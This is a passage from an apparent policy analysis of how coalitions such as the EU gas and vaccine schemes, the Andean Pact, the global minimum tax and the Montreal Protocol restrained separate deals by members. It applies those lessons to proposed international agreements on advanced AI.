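The talks produced nothing. In January 2014 The Moscow Times, citing the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reported that the Commission no longer insisted on a review (*Europe Drops Demand to Review South Stream Agreements*, 2014). If so, the change did not last. In June the Commission was still saying that the pipeline broke EU rules on procurement and on the separation of gas supply from pipelines (The Moscow Times, 2014). Oettinger called further negotiations pointless while Russia was challenging the EU's energy rules at the World Trade Organization.

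Assenova (2013) judged in *Gazprom Agreements on South Stream Breach EU Law* that the December finding effectively put construction on hold, but Bulgaria kept preparing to build for another six months. It suspended work in June 2014, days after the Commission opened infringement proceedings over how Bulgaria had awarded the construction contracts. In such proceedings the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. On 1 December 2014 President Vladimir Putin cancelled the project, blaming the EU's obstruction and Bulgaria's failure to give permission.

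Putin had other reasons to cancel. Oil prices, which influenced the price of Gazprom's gas, had fallen steeply, Western sanctions over the annexation of Crimea had made it harder for Russian companies to borrow, and the United States had opposed the pipeline. But the legal obstacle was real, and it was stronger because South Stream needed a permit from every country along its route, whereas the firm in the five-state example needed only three signatures to end the safety condition. A halt in Bulgaria, where the pipeline was to come ashore, was enough to stop the whole project.

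Russia then built TurkStream, which crosses the Black Sea to Turkey. Its gas began flowing through Bulgaria and Serbia to Hungary in 2020 and 2021. Bulgaria's state company operates the Bulgarian section, and outside shippers can book capacity. The EU's rules changed who controls the pipe on EU territory, but several of the same countries still bought gas from the same supplier.

### Reporting after signature

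The Commission examined the South Stream agreements just as a new procedure was taking effect. The European Union's *Decision No 994/2012/EU* (2012) required governments to submit their existing energy agreements with non-EU countries by 17 February 2013 and gave the Commission nine months to raise doubts about their legality. Governments had to submit new agreements only on ratification and could choose whether to tell the Commission about negotiations. They had to send a draft for review only if they could not decide for themselves whether it was lawful, so a government that was confident of its draft's legality could avoid this review.

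According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the Decision 994/2012/EU* (2016), members submitted 124 agreements. About 60% covered general cooperation, some with countries as distant as Cuba and Vietnam, and raised no concerns. The rest covered matters such as supplies and pipelines, and the Commission doubted the legality of 17 of them, about a third. In 2013 it asked nine governments to amend or end those agreements. The South Stream signatories were probably among the nine.

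By February 2016 no government had managed to do either, although some agreements had lapsed on their own. The agreements behind South Stream were hard to undo even though the pipeline project had collapsed more than a year earlier.

The Commission's explanation was mostly legal. Agreements between governments are binding under international law, and many of these had no early termination clause. Renegotiating one required the other country's consent, and a government that stopped applying one could face a compensation claim before international arbitrators. The threat of infringement proceedings was therefore much weaker, because a government that complied with EU law would breach its agreement with Russia. Ministers who had publicly defended a deal also had a political reason to leave it alone.

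No government used the voluntary parts by submitting a draft for checking or giving notice of a negotiation, although the Commission observed that governments were clearly talking to outside countries about pipelines and supplies. This counts against any rule that relies on members to volunteer their plans. The weak check after signature was the outcome of what the Commission called "tough inter-institutional negotiations" in 2012.

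### Review before signature

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) compared five options for handling members' energy agreements with other countries. The Commission could keep the existing system and pursue more infringement cases, write model clauses, require governments to submit draft agreements, require them to admit a Commission observer to their talks, or, most ambitiously, negotiate energy agreements for the whole EU. It chose compulsory review of drafts. It doubted that compulsory model clauses would be enough, partly because a member with little bargaining power might fail to get the other country to accept them.

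The European Union's *Decision (EU) 2017/684* (2017) turned this into a procedure for agreements on gas and oil:

1. Before opening negotiations, the government tells the Commission in writing that it intends to negotiate, and what about.
2. During the talks, the Commission may give legal advice. It may attend as an observer if the government agrees in writing.
3. Once the two sides have settled the main elements, but before they formally close the talks, the government submits the draft with its annexes.
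4. The Commission has five weeks to raise doubts about whether the draft complies with EU law. If it stays silent, the government may sign.
5. If it raises doubts, it has until the twelfth week after submission to give an opinion. Silence again counts as no objection.
6. The government may not sign until the Commission has answered or the time has run out. It must then take "utmost account" of any opinion.
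7. After ratification, the government submits the final text. If it has departed from the opinion, it must explain why in writing.

The third step matters most because it comes when there is a text to examine, but before either side has bound itself or had to defend the result in public. The procedure also gives a government an excuse to reopen talks with the other side, since it can say that it is not allowed to sign yet.

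The Commission can delay a deal for about three months but cannot refuse it. If a government signs against the Commission's opinion, the remedy is again an infringement case. That case would face the same difficulty as after 2013, because the agreement would bind the government under international law.

The review is also limited to legality. During the talks, the Commission may remind a government of the EU's energy policy and of solidarity among members, but it cannot consider them in its legal assessment. A lawful agreement that made a country far more dependent on Gazprom would therefore pass.

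The Commission shares the drafts and finished agreements it receives with other members unless the government marks them confidential. A government that claims confidentiality must still provide a summary of a finished agreement but not of a draft, so other members may learn of a deal only after ratification. Secrecy at the draft stage works against one stated purpose of sharing, which was to strengthen members' bargaining power.

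The Commission had proposed a wider rule, but the final version limited the compulsory check to gas and oil, according to *Intergovernmental agreements in the field of energy* (Erbach, 2017), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission also wanted governments to report non-binding texts such as memoranda of understanding, which it warned can go into great detail about pipelines. The final decision made this reporting optional. Neither decision covered contracts between companies. A review rule for AI deals with the same exceptions would miss most of those deals.

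It is hard to tell how well the review has worked. Ciszewski (2018), a Commission official, reported "several notifications" in the first sixteen months in *Update on implementation of the IGA Decision (EU) 2017/684* and said that the Commission published no documents on how it applied the decision. Even a few drafts were an improvement on none. But if the Commission persuaded a government to drop an unlawful clause, outsiders could not tell that the draft had ever contained one.

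### Nord Stream 2 and Hungary

Gazprom's next large project for the EU, the Nord Stream 2 pipeline under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany, needed no new agreement between governments, so the Commission had no draft to review. A Gazprom subsidiary owned the pipeline, five European energy companies helped to finance it, and the German government long described it as a commercial matter. In 2017 the Commission asked member states for a mandate to negotiate with Russia about the pipeline, but they did not grant one.

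Two years later the EU extended its gas-market rules to pipelines arriving from outside countries. The Gazprom subsidiary building Nord Stream 2 now had to be certified as meeting the rules on separating gas supply from pipeline operation. The subsidiary finished the pipeline in 2021, but the German regulator had not yet certified it when Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted the process on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Explosions damaged the pipeline that September, and it has never carried gas commercially. The certification rule delayed the opening long enough for a political decision to stop it.

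In September 2021, Hungary's state-owned energy group signed contracts with Gazprom for 4.5 billion cubic metres of gas a year for 15 years. The Hungarian government had promoted the deal, but the 2017 procedure did not apply because companies signed it. A separate 2017 EU law required companies to report very large gas contracts, but only after concluding them.

The EU finally dealt with such contracts by phasing in a ban on Russian gas, whether it arrives by pipeline or as liquefied natural gas (LNG) (European Parliament, 2026). Member states approved the regulation by majority vote in January 2026 over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. European Pravda's *EU to begin phasing out Russian gas on 3 February* (2026) gives the dates.

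| Type of contract | Ban on Russian LNG | Ban on Russian pipeline gas |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 25 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Long-term | 1 January 2027 | 30 September 2027 |

A government whose gas stores are too low may delay the final deadline by a month. The ban covers private contracts, and nobody has to judge individual deals to apply it. But it came almost four years after the invasion, when most members had already found other suppliers. They could hardly have agreed on it while they still depended on Gazprom.

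In the gas cases, the duty to report agreements achieved almost nothing by itself. The EU's market rules were the main limit on separate deals, because they applied to the pipelines themselves and the Commission could enforce them in court. Joint buying was barely a factor, since members kept bargaining with Gazprom separately.

### The vaccine agreement

With vaccines, the danger was that the richest members could reserve the first doses for themselves. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands began negotiating together in May 2020, before anyone had a Covid-19 vaccine. On 13 June the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). Five days later the EU started its joint purchasing scheme, whose negotiators took over the deal for all 27 members.

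The scheme was possible because members had changed an emergency-support regulation in April to let the Commission negotiate for them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision approving the agreement with Member States on procuring Covid-19 vaccines* (2020) put the scheme into effect. Under the terms in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020), the Commission would sign advance purchase agreements, paying part of a manufacturer's costs early in return for the right to buy a given number of doses. The states would then buy the doses themselves.

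Under Article 7, participants agreed not to arrange their own advance purchases from a manufacturer whose vaccine the Commission was buying for the group. When the Commission planned a contract that obliged states to buy, however, each state had five working days to opt out. A state that opted out could negotiate with the manufacturer itself, but only after the joint contract had been signed, so it would start behind the group.

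In return, members shared the risk of backing vaccines that might fail. The Commission put €2.15 billion into the fund for early payments, and the states added €750 million. The early payments counted towards the price of the doses. Each state was entitled to doses in proportion to its population, so Malta did not have to outbid Germany. Every state also had a seat on the steering board that approved contracts.

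Seven states, including all four from the earlier alliance, supplied negotiators to work alongside the Commission, which may have made it easier for the four to give up their head start. Negotiations with a manufacturer needed the support of only four states. If the money ran out, four or more states could pay for a further contract without the rest, so a reluctant minority could not block the others.

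By November 2021 the Commission had signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers for up to 4.6 billion doses, at an expected cost of about €71 billion. Buying together may not have lowered the price members paid. The auditors put the average price at about €15 a dose, while Britain, buying alone, paid less, about £10. The comparison is rough because the EU and Britain ordered different mixes of vaccines.

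### Germany's memorandum and Hungary's outside suppliers

The EU's limits on separate vaccine contracts faced their hardest test in early 2021, when doses were scarce. The EU had begun buying later than Britain and the United States, and none of its advance purchase agreements explicitly gave it priority if worldwide demand exceeded supply. By the end of June, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen had each delivered only a third of the doses in their contracts.

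Germany had already made its own arrangement in September 2020, when its health ministry signed a memorandum with BioNTech, the German company that developed a vaccine with Pfizer, for 30 million doses on top of Germany's EU share. This was three months after the joint agreement and two months before the EU signed its first contract with the two companies. The government maintained that it had followed the EU's rules. It could argue that a memorandum is not a purchase, but if that argument were accepted, any member state could reserve doses in the same way.

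On 12 January 2021 the EU's health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, told all the health ministers in a letter that she had heard some member states might have intended to sign separate contracts, though she named none (Kyriakides 2021). She reminded them that Article 7 was binding and that only states that had opted out could negotiate alone. A side deal for the same vaccine could disrupt other members' deliveries, because the schedules would probably overlap. She asked for copies of any such agreement and told members that wanted more doses to ask the Commission to buy them for all interested members.

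A month later the EU signed a second contract with Pfizer and BioNTech, for 200 million doses and an option on 100 million more. This let members jointly get what Germany had sought alone. The Commission did not take Germany to court, and no published evidence shows that the memorandum delayed anyone else's doses.

In January 2021 Hungary went outside the scheme and ordered 2 million doses of Russia's Sputnik V and 5 million from the Chinese manufacturer Sinopharm. Article 7 did not forbid this, because the ban covered only manufacturers the Commission was dealing with. The EU's medicines regulator had authorised neither vaccine, so Hungary used its own emergency approvals. For a few months it vaccinated faster than almost any other member state, and it kept receiving its share of the joint doses.

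These purchases took nothing from the other members, since neither supplier was delivering under an EU contract. They did make the EU look less united, and Slovakia soon ordered Sputnik V too. But Hungarians who had received the Sinopharm vaccine found travel harder that summer, because other members were only required to recognise vaccines authorised by the EU's regulator. This rule worked a little like a penalty for leaving the group, though nobody designed it as one.

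### Enforcement against the supplier

The joint contracts also bound the manufacturers, each of which guaranteed that it had no other contract that conflicted with the EU's. Such a guarantee can discourage separate deals even if no member ever faces a penalty, because it gives the supplier a reason to refuse them.

The EU's contract with AstraZeneca was hard to enforce at first. The company delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter of 2021, and the Commission sued it under Belgian law. In June a Brussels court found that AstraZeneca had deliberately breached the contract by reserving two factories to supply Britain. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission and AstraZeneca settled in September on a new schedule, and the Commission dropped its claims for compensation. By then Pfizer and BioNTech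 had made up much of the shortfall.

Members that give up separate deals also need a way to monitor whoever negotiates for them. In March 2021 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, conducted the first talks with Pfizer on the largest contract herself, without the joint negotiating team. The auditors found that this went against the Commission's own decision on vaccine purchases, and the Commission gave them no information about the talks. The contract, for 900 million doses with an option for 900 million more, left the EU mainly dependent on one supplier until the end of 2023.

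The shared benefit probably did more than Article 7 to hold the vaccine scheme together. The Commission never took a member to court under the clause, and Germany's memorandum shows that the clause did not deter everyone. But a member that left would have lost its guaranteed share when manufacturers had few doses to spare, and small states would have had to wait behind much larger buyers. The clause did help, because it gave Kyriakides a specific rule to cite.

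The pressure was much lower by May 2021, when the EU signed the large Pfizer contract. Hungary opted out, as the rules allowed. The remaining members were still a very large customer, so Pfizer had no reason to withdraw its offer, and the purchase went ahead.

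## The Andean investment code and the global minimum tax

The EU could limit separate gas and vaccine contracts because its members already shared a court and a budget. Two groups with weaker institutions have tried to stop their members from undercutting one another to attract multinational companies. In 1970 five South American countries agreed on common limits for foreign investors, and within four years one of them was offering investors better terms. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum tax on large companies, which lets one government collect tax that another has agreed not to charge.

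### What Decision 24 required

Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru founded the Andean Pact in 1969 to build a common market, and Venezuela joined in 1973. A company needs only one factory in a common market to sell to every member, so each government is more tempted to undercut the others by offering the company better terms.

The members responded with a joint code, Decision 24. They adopted it on 31 December 1970, and it took effect the following June, according to the Andean Community's *Decision No. 24* (1970). The members were open to foreign companies. The preamble to the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decision 24* (1970) repeats an earlier declaration that foreign capital could contribute a great deal to development, provided it built up capital in the host country, left room for national investors and did not obstruct integration.

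A British telegram in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Andean group in Latin America* (1970) summarised the terms of the code, which the governments had agreed on Christmas Eve. Foreign companies had to sell 51% of their shares to national investors, within 15 years in Chile, Colombia and Peru and within 20 in Bolivia and Ecuador, the poorer members. Investors from other pact countries counted as national. Companies could send home profits of no more than 14% of their investment each year. In return, companies that complied could sell duty-free in all the pact countries.

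*Andean Code Analysis* (Abbott, 1975) refers to the aim that no member should gain a significant economic advantage over the others. But exceptions and escape clauses let each government adapt the rules to its own policies, so the members never applied exactly the same terms.

### Chile's better offer

The military government that took power in Chile in September 1973 announced four months later that it would cut tariffs and remove other import barriers, according to Sáez (2023). In 1974, during a serious economic crisis, it issued Decree Law 600 to attract foreign investors. Pelegrí and Winter explain in *Chile* that under this law the state in effect signs a contract with each investor. The news agency IPS reports that the decree removed all limits on taking capital out of the country, while the Andean rules still allowed only 20%.

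Chile was therefore acting against the joint position while still a member. In the earlier five-state example, companies approached the states, but Chile wanted investment badly enough to make the offer itself.

In 1976 the other members partly met Chile's demands by raising the annual limit on profits sent abroad from 14% to 20% of the investment. That was not enough for Chile, which also rejected the high common tariff that the pact was planning. As the dispute reached a crisis, the other five agreed among themselves on tariffs and the treatment of foreign investment, according to *Pacto Andino y libre comercio* (Ffrench-Davis, 1977). Chile left by mutual agreement in 1976.

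Unnamed people close to the talks told IPS that Decision 24 was the formal reason for Chile's exit, while Sáez emphasises the clash over trade policy. Both probably mattered, and the tariff dispute helps to explain why Chile had so little to lose by leaving. A member that left lost its privileged access to the other members' markets, which should have worked like the exit charge in the five-state example. But the pact's high external tariff was meant to shelter producers inside the market, and Chile was opening its economy to the whole world, so it no longer put much value on that access.

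### One defector or a costly rule

Chile's exit had some effect on the code, which the members loosened the same year. *Briefing of the Andean Pact* (Tono, 9 December 1976) reported that recent developments had set off an open debate among the members about the pact's original philosophy.

However, the code outlived Chile's membership by more than ten years. If Chile had drawn large numbers of investors away, the other five would have had a strong reason to match its terms quickly. They changed some limits but kept the basic approach until 1987, when they replaced Decision 24 with Decision 220, which gave each government more freedom to set its own terms. The preamble to the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decision 220* stresses the importance of foreign capital and modern technology for development. The Andean Community's *Decision No. 291* (1991) then replaced Decision 220 with a regime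 that generally gave foreign investors the same rights as national ones.

The debt crisis that began in 1982 better explains these later changes. Foreign banks largely stopped lending to Latin American governments, which then needed direct investment much more. The pact would have faced that pressure even if Chile had stayed.

It is hard to tell from total investment flows whether the code cost its members money. The economist Tironi examined the code's effect on capital inflows in work based on his 1976 doctoral thesis. By 1976, Chile had been offering its own terms for only two years, and investors take longer than that to plan a mine or a factory. Chile's previous government had also nationalised the large copper mines, which would have deterred investors under any code. As Abbott notes, the quadrupling of oil prices had made Venezuela a new economic power, so companies had a reason to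 invest there whatever the rules. A fair test would compare only manufacturing investment, before and after 1971, in each member and in a similar country outside the pact.

The order of events suggests that the code weakened mainly because its members came to doubt that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Chile did so first, partly because its politics had changed sharply. A stronger penalty might have kept Chile in for a while, but it would not have made the code more attractive to the others once they needed the money.

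### A floor that other countries can enforce

The Andean members had no way to cancel the advantage that an investor gained in Chile, but the global minimum tax lets countries cancel such advantages. Countries negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, in a wider group called the Inclusive Framework. The group now has 147 members. According to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, over 135 of them joined the plan in October 2021.

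The tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Such a group should pay an effective rate of at least 15% in each country where it operates. The effective rate is the tax the group pays there divided by its profit there, whatever the official rate may be. If it falls below 15%, governments may charge a top-up tax. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) gives the order in which they can do so:

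1. The country where the profit arises can collect the top-up itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect it, under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it among themselves, under the undertaxed profits rule.

The charge excludes a part of the profit based on the company's staff and physical assets in the country, because the rules mainly target profits that companies book where they do little.

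No country has to adopt the global minimum tax, but members of the Inclusive Framework have agreed to accept the top-up taxes that others charge under its rules, including the order in which countries collect them, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). A low-tax state that stays out can therefore still fail to protect the companies it hosts from the tax. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had written the tax into law, GGI reports.

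### A secret favour worked through

Suppose a group's subsidiary makes a profit of €100 million in country L. L normally taxes profits at 15%, so the group pays €15 million. L's finance minister then secretly agrees to charge it only 5%. Without a minimum tax, the group pays €5 million and saves €10 million.

Under the minimum tax, its effective rate of 5% in L is ten points too low. Suppose the subsidiary can exclude €20 million of the profit based on its staff and buildings. The top-up is then 10% of the remaining €80 million, or €8 million. The table shows who receives it, in millions of euros.

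| Case | Tax paid to L | Tax paid elsewhere | Total | Group's gain from the favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favour | 15 | 0 | 15 | – |
| Favour, no minimum tax | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Favour, L charges the top-up | 13 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| Favour, parent's country charges it | 5 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Favour, other countries share it | 5 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

If L leaves the top-up tax to other states, it gives up €10 million, of which the company keeps €2 million and foreign treasuries collect €8 million. The company will not offer L much in return for €2 million, so L has little reason to make the deal.

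Keeping the deal secret doesn't help either. The group has to file a return that includes its profits, taxes and effective rate in each country, and tax authorities exchange this information. Officials in the parent's country don't need to know that L's minister signed anything, because the 5% rate is enough to trigger the charge. Governments in the EU's early gas scheme could withhold the drafts of their agreements, but here a company would have to falsify its return to hide the favour, and would risk prosecution.

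The rules also give L a reason to adopt the tax itself. Israel has a standard company tax rate of 23% but has charged many multinationals between 6% and 12% to attract them. Its parliament passed a domestic top-up tax that took effect at the start of 2026, because otherwise the parent companies' countries would collect the top-up, according to Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub* (2026). A company paying 6% on a profit of €100 million could owe up to €9 million more. The implementing regulations later stalled in committee, but the dispute was about tax relief for charitable donations.

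Ireland, which long attracted companies with a 12.5% corporate tax rate, has also gained. The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the government expects the 15% rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. A low-tax government that follows the minimum tax rules collects money that another treasury would otherwise take, whereas a government that kept its promise under Decision 24 could lose investment to a neighbour.

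### Favours in another form

A government that cannot cut a company's tax can instead try to return the money, for example through a payment available only to companies charged the top-up tax. If a domestic top-up tax came with such benefits, it could lose its recognised status, and other countries would no longer have to accept it as full payment of the minimum tax. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) notes that detailed guidance on these benefits was still to come in September. Most countries had so far assessed only their own laws, and reviews by other members were due to start soon.

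Since January 2026, however, the rules have let a company count certain tax incentives as tax paid, provided that they are "generally available" and depend on what it spends or produces in the country. A secret favour for one company would not qualify. The limit is usually 5.5% of either payroll or the yearly depreciation of physical assets, whichever is larger. Suppose that L openly offered every company a credit for research spending, and that the subsidiary's payroll was €60 million and its depreciation lower. The subsidiary could count up to €3.3 million of the credit as tax paid. Counting the full amount would raise its effective rate from 5% to 8.3% and cut its top-up from €8 million to about €5.4 million.

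The global minimum tax sets a floor only for taxes on profits, so governments can still compete by offering cheap land, cheap electricity or lighter regulation. An AI company choosing where to build might care more about these than about tax.

### The American objection

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the global minimum tax deal would have "no force or effect" in the United States (Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026)). His administration objected most to the undertaxed profits rule. Under this rule, if an American group paid too little tax on its profits at home, a foreign government could charge one of the group's foreign subsidiaries for the difference, even though the United States had never adopted the tax.

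The rule was hard to escape because countries could apply it without the consent of the country where the profit arose. Washington called it an extraterritorial tax. At least thirty countries planned to adopt it by the end of 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US* (2025), so the United States could not have solved its problem by persuading one or two of them.

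Instead, Congress prepared to retaliate against all of them. In May 2025 its tax bill included a new section 899, which would have added US taxes on the US income of people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes" (Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* (2026)). No company or government offered the thirty countries anything to drop the rule. The table above leaves out this kind of threat, because cancelling a company's gain from a favour does not protect a government's own investors from retaliation.

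The G7, a group of large rich democracies that includes the United States, reached an understanding on 28 June 2025. It would fully exempt the domestic and foreign profits of American corporate groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. The G7 (2025) called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding, and Congress passed the bill without that section. Many other members of the Inclusive Framework worried that the exemption would undermine the tax and put their own companies at a disadvantage.

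### The final terms

All 147 members agreed to the exemption on 5 January 2026, as part of a package that also simplified the tax. It applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. A group whose parent company is in a qualifying country can choose to have its top-up tax under the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules set to zero.

The conditions do not mention the United States. A country qualifies if it has an official company tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on a large share of big groups' domestic income, and a broad tax on their foreign income. There must also be no material risk that these groups pay less than 15% overall, at home or abroad. The laws must have been in place before 2026, although other countries can apply for assessment in 2027 or 2028. In January the United States was the only country listed as qualifying, according to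 EY (2026).

The global floor applies country by country, whereas the test for the exemption looks at foreign operations together. The two systems can therefore give different results, although supporters can argue that American groups already pay a minimum tax and that a second one would duplicate it. If an American group earns €100 million in L, taxed at 5%, and €100 million in another country, taxed at 25%, its average rate is 15%. It would still owe €8 million on its profit in L under the global floor, but it might owe nothing under a system that averages the two, and L's favour could be worth the full €10 million again.

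The exemption doesn't cover the domestic top-up tax, which limits this problem. If L charges this tax, the American subsidiary still pays €13 million. The United States must credit the tax on the same terms as other foreign taxes, so some of the cost may fall on the American treasury instead of the company. By May 2026, 50 countries and territories had completed the initial recognition process for a domestic top-up tax, RegFollower reports.

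A host might now want to drop its domestic tax, since other countries would no longer collect the forgone revenue from American groups. But the tax would lose its recognised status if the host exempted only those groups. Suppose L hosts five subsidiaries like the one above, three of them American, and collects €40 million from its domestic tax. If L dropped the tax, the American groups would keep €24 million, before any US tax, and other governments would collect €16 million from the other two groups. L would give up that €16 million without becoming more attractive to anyone.

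L could try to avoid this by taxing only companies that would otherwise face a top-up abroad. American groups would then pay nothing extra, while L kept the revenue from everyone else. The September 2026 guidance closes off this option, because such taxes generally no longer count towards the 15%. A country that hosts almost only American companies would still lose little by dropping its top-up tax, so the pressure to drop it is strongest there.

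Ireland hosts many American multinationals. Its Finance Bill adopts the exemption from 1 January 2026 but keeps the domestic top-up tax for American groups, according to The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). Repealing the tax would deprive the government of revenue it is already counting on.

### What the exemption cost the rule

The United States negotiated a single exemption with the whole group, openly and with conditions. In its campaign against the International Criminal Court, by contrast, it had signed immunity agreements with one government at a time. Negotiating jointly probably helped the governments keep their domestic top-up taxes. Thirty governments bargaining separately under the threat of section 899 might have given up more, or dropped the tax altogether to protect their investors.

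The concession was still large, because many of the biggest multinationals are American. It also made the rule less self-enforcing. When a host country refuses to collect the top-up tax from a non-American group, another country collects it instead. For American groups, the minimum tax now depends mostly on the host's own willingness to collect it, as Decision 24 depended on each member's willingness to apply it.

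Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* (2026) suggests that other countries may redesign their tax systems to qualify, or that companies may move their headquarters to the United States. The Inclusive Framework has promised to review the evidence by 2029, including whether groups have moved their headquarters or shifted more profits to low-tax places without a domestic top-up tax. It has committed to act on any substantial risk but has not said how. The United States is a member and could resist a remedy aimed at its own companies. A country that qualifies must report major changes to its tax laws within three months, but the terms provide only that the other members will then "consider the best path forward".

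## Which designs could hold an AI coalition together

Earlier coalitions tried several ways to stop their members from making separate deals. The table shows what each achieved and where it failed. The table also includes the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that have not joined.

| Design | Where governments tried it | What it achieved | Where it broke |
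|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | EU toolbox on 5G suppliers | 23 of 27 states had a framework by 2026 | Many states never used their powers, and Hungary had no framework after six years |
| Common minimum terms | EU conditions on US immunity agreements | Every EU member refused the American text | Candidate countries that refused lost US aid |
| Prior review | EU check on gas and oil agreements | Officials see a draft while a government can still change it | It misses contracts between companies, and a government may sign against advice |
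| Joint purchasing with exclusivity | EU vaccine scheme | Members shared doses by population | Germany reserved extra doses for itself |
| A floor that others can enforce | Global minimum tax | A secret tax favour gains a company little | The United States won an exemption after threatening retaliation |
| Benefits lost on exit | Access to the Andean market | Five members kept the investment code until 1987 | Chile left because it no longer valued the benefit |
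| Ban on trade with non-members | Montreal Protocol | Every UN member had joined by 2009 | Some factories went on making a banned chemical |

### The Montreal Protocol's trade rule

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosols. If only some countries had stopped making them, production could have moved to the rest. Article 4 therefore required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect in January 1989. Bans on exporting the chemicals to non-members, and on importing goods that contained them, came later. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt.

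The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Most of the market had therefore joined before the ban began. A government that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and it would lose more with each new member. In the earlier example of five states, by contrast, a state that left still benefited from the others' restraint.

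Other things helped. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. In 1990 richer members agreed to pay poorer members' costs through a fund, and China and India joined within the next two years. Members hardly had to use the trade ban because nearly every country joined, so it is hard to tell how much the ban contributed. It also did not stop members from cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

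States without frontier developers would be in nearly the opposite position. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. If the signatories of the Call refused to trade in AI with outsiders, they would mostly cut themselves off from the best models. The US government is best placed to use a Montreal rule on AI today. Such a rule would also be harder to enforce for AI than for CFCs, because customs officers can find a shipment of chemicals, but a company can supply a model over the internet from anywhere.

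### The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have nevertheless designed an agreement for mid-sized states that relies on trade. It is meant to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. This goes far beyond what the Call's signatories want, as they do not ask for a slowdown. The designers argue that a mid-sized state that does nothing is making a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower and hoping the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage.

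Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, members would respond with stronger export controls, then targeted sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous research amounts to an imminent armed attack.

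The agreement would set the response to each breach in advance, and all members would apply it together. This is meant to spread retaliation across the whole group. The EU's draft cybersecurity law had no reported plan for doing that. Acting together lowers each member's risk but does not remove it, because an outside power can still choose which member to punish.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, states could show they were willing to take part without bearing the cost of trade restrictions too weak to work. On rough 2025 figures, the twenty states that signed the Call at its launch produce about 15% of the world's output but have about 6% of its people. Adding India would take them past the population threshold but leave them just short on output, at about 19%. Without India, they would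 need several other large countries to reach the population threshold, and India has shown more interest in Washington's "pro-innovation" approach than in the Call.

The threshold is also weaker than the Montreal Protocol's, which was based on consumption of the controlled chemicals, because states with a fifth of the world's GDP might have very few of its AI chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has a similar aim but starts from the assumption that the United States and China would be key members. According to MIRI, members would gain access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services. A state that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping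 to neutralise its own chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it raced to build superintelligence.

These terms would heavily penalize leaving, as a strong exit charge should. But they work because the founders would control the chips. A coalition led by Norway, Canada and Singapore could not credibly threaten the same penalties.

### Leicht's objection and his alternative

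Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the Conjecture and ControlAI plan correctly identifies what mid-sized states would have to do to change AI development abroad, and that these requirements show why they should not try. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". A member would lose trade as soon as the embargoes began, but would benefit only if the others stayed in for years. The United States could then offer relief to whichever government gave in first.

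Leicht's objection goes beyond this plan. He thinks governments with strained budgets will not spend scarce bargaining power on a global good. He argues that foreign rules for American companies worked best when officials could write them with little public attention, but AI now gets plenty of attention and Washington watches for such rules. If an EU requirement became a real burden, a developer could ask the American government for help. He also fears that open talk of constraining the United States from outside makes any treaty harder to get. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats his critique as one of the main strands in the debate about these states, separate from which laws they have passed.

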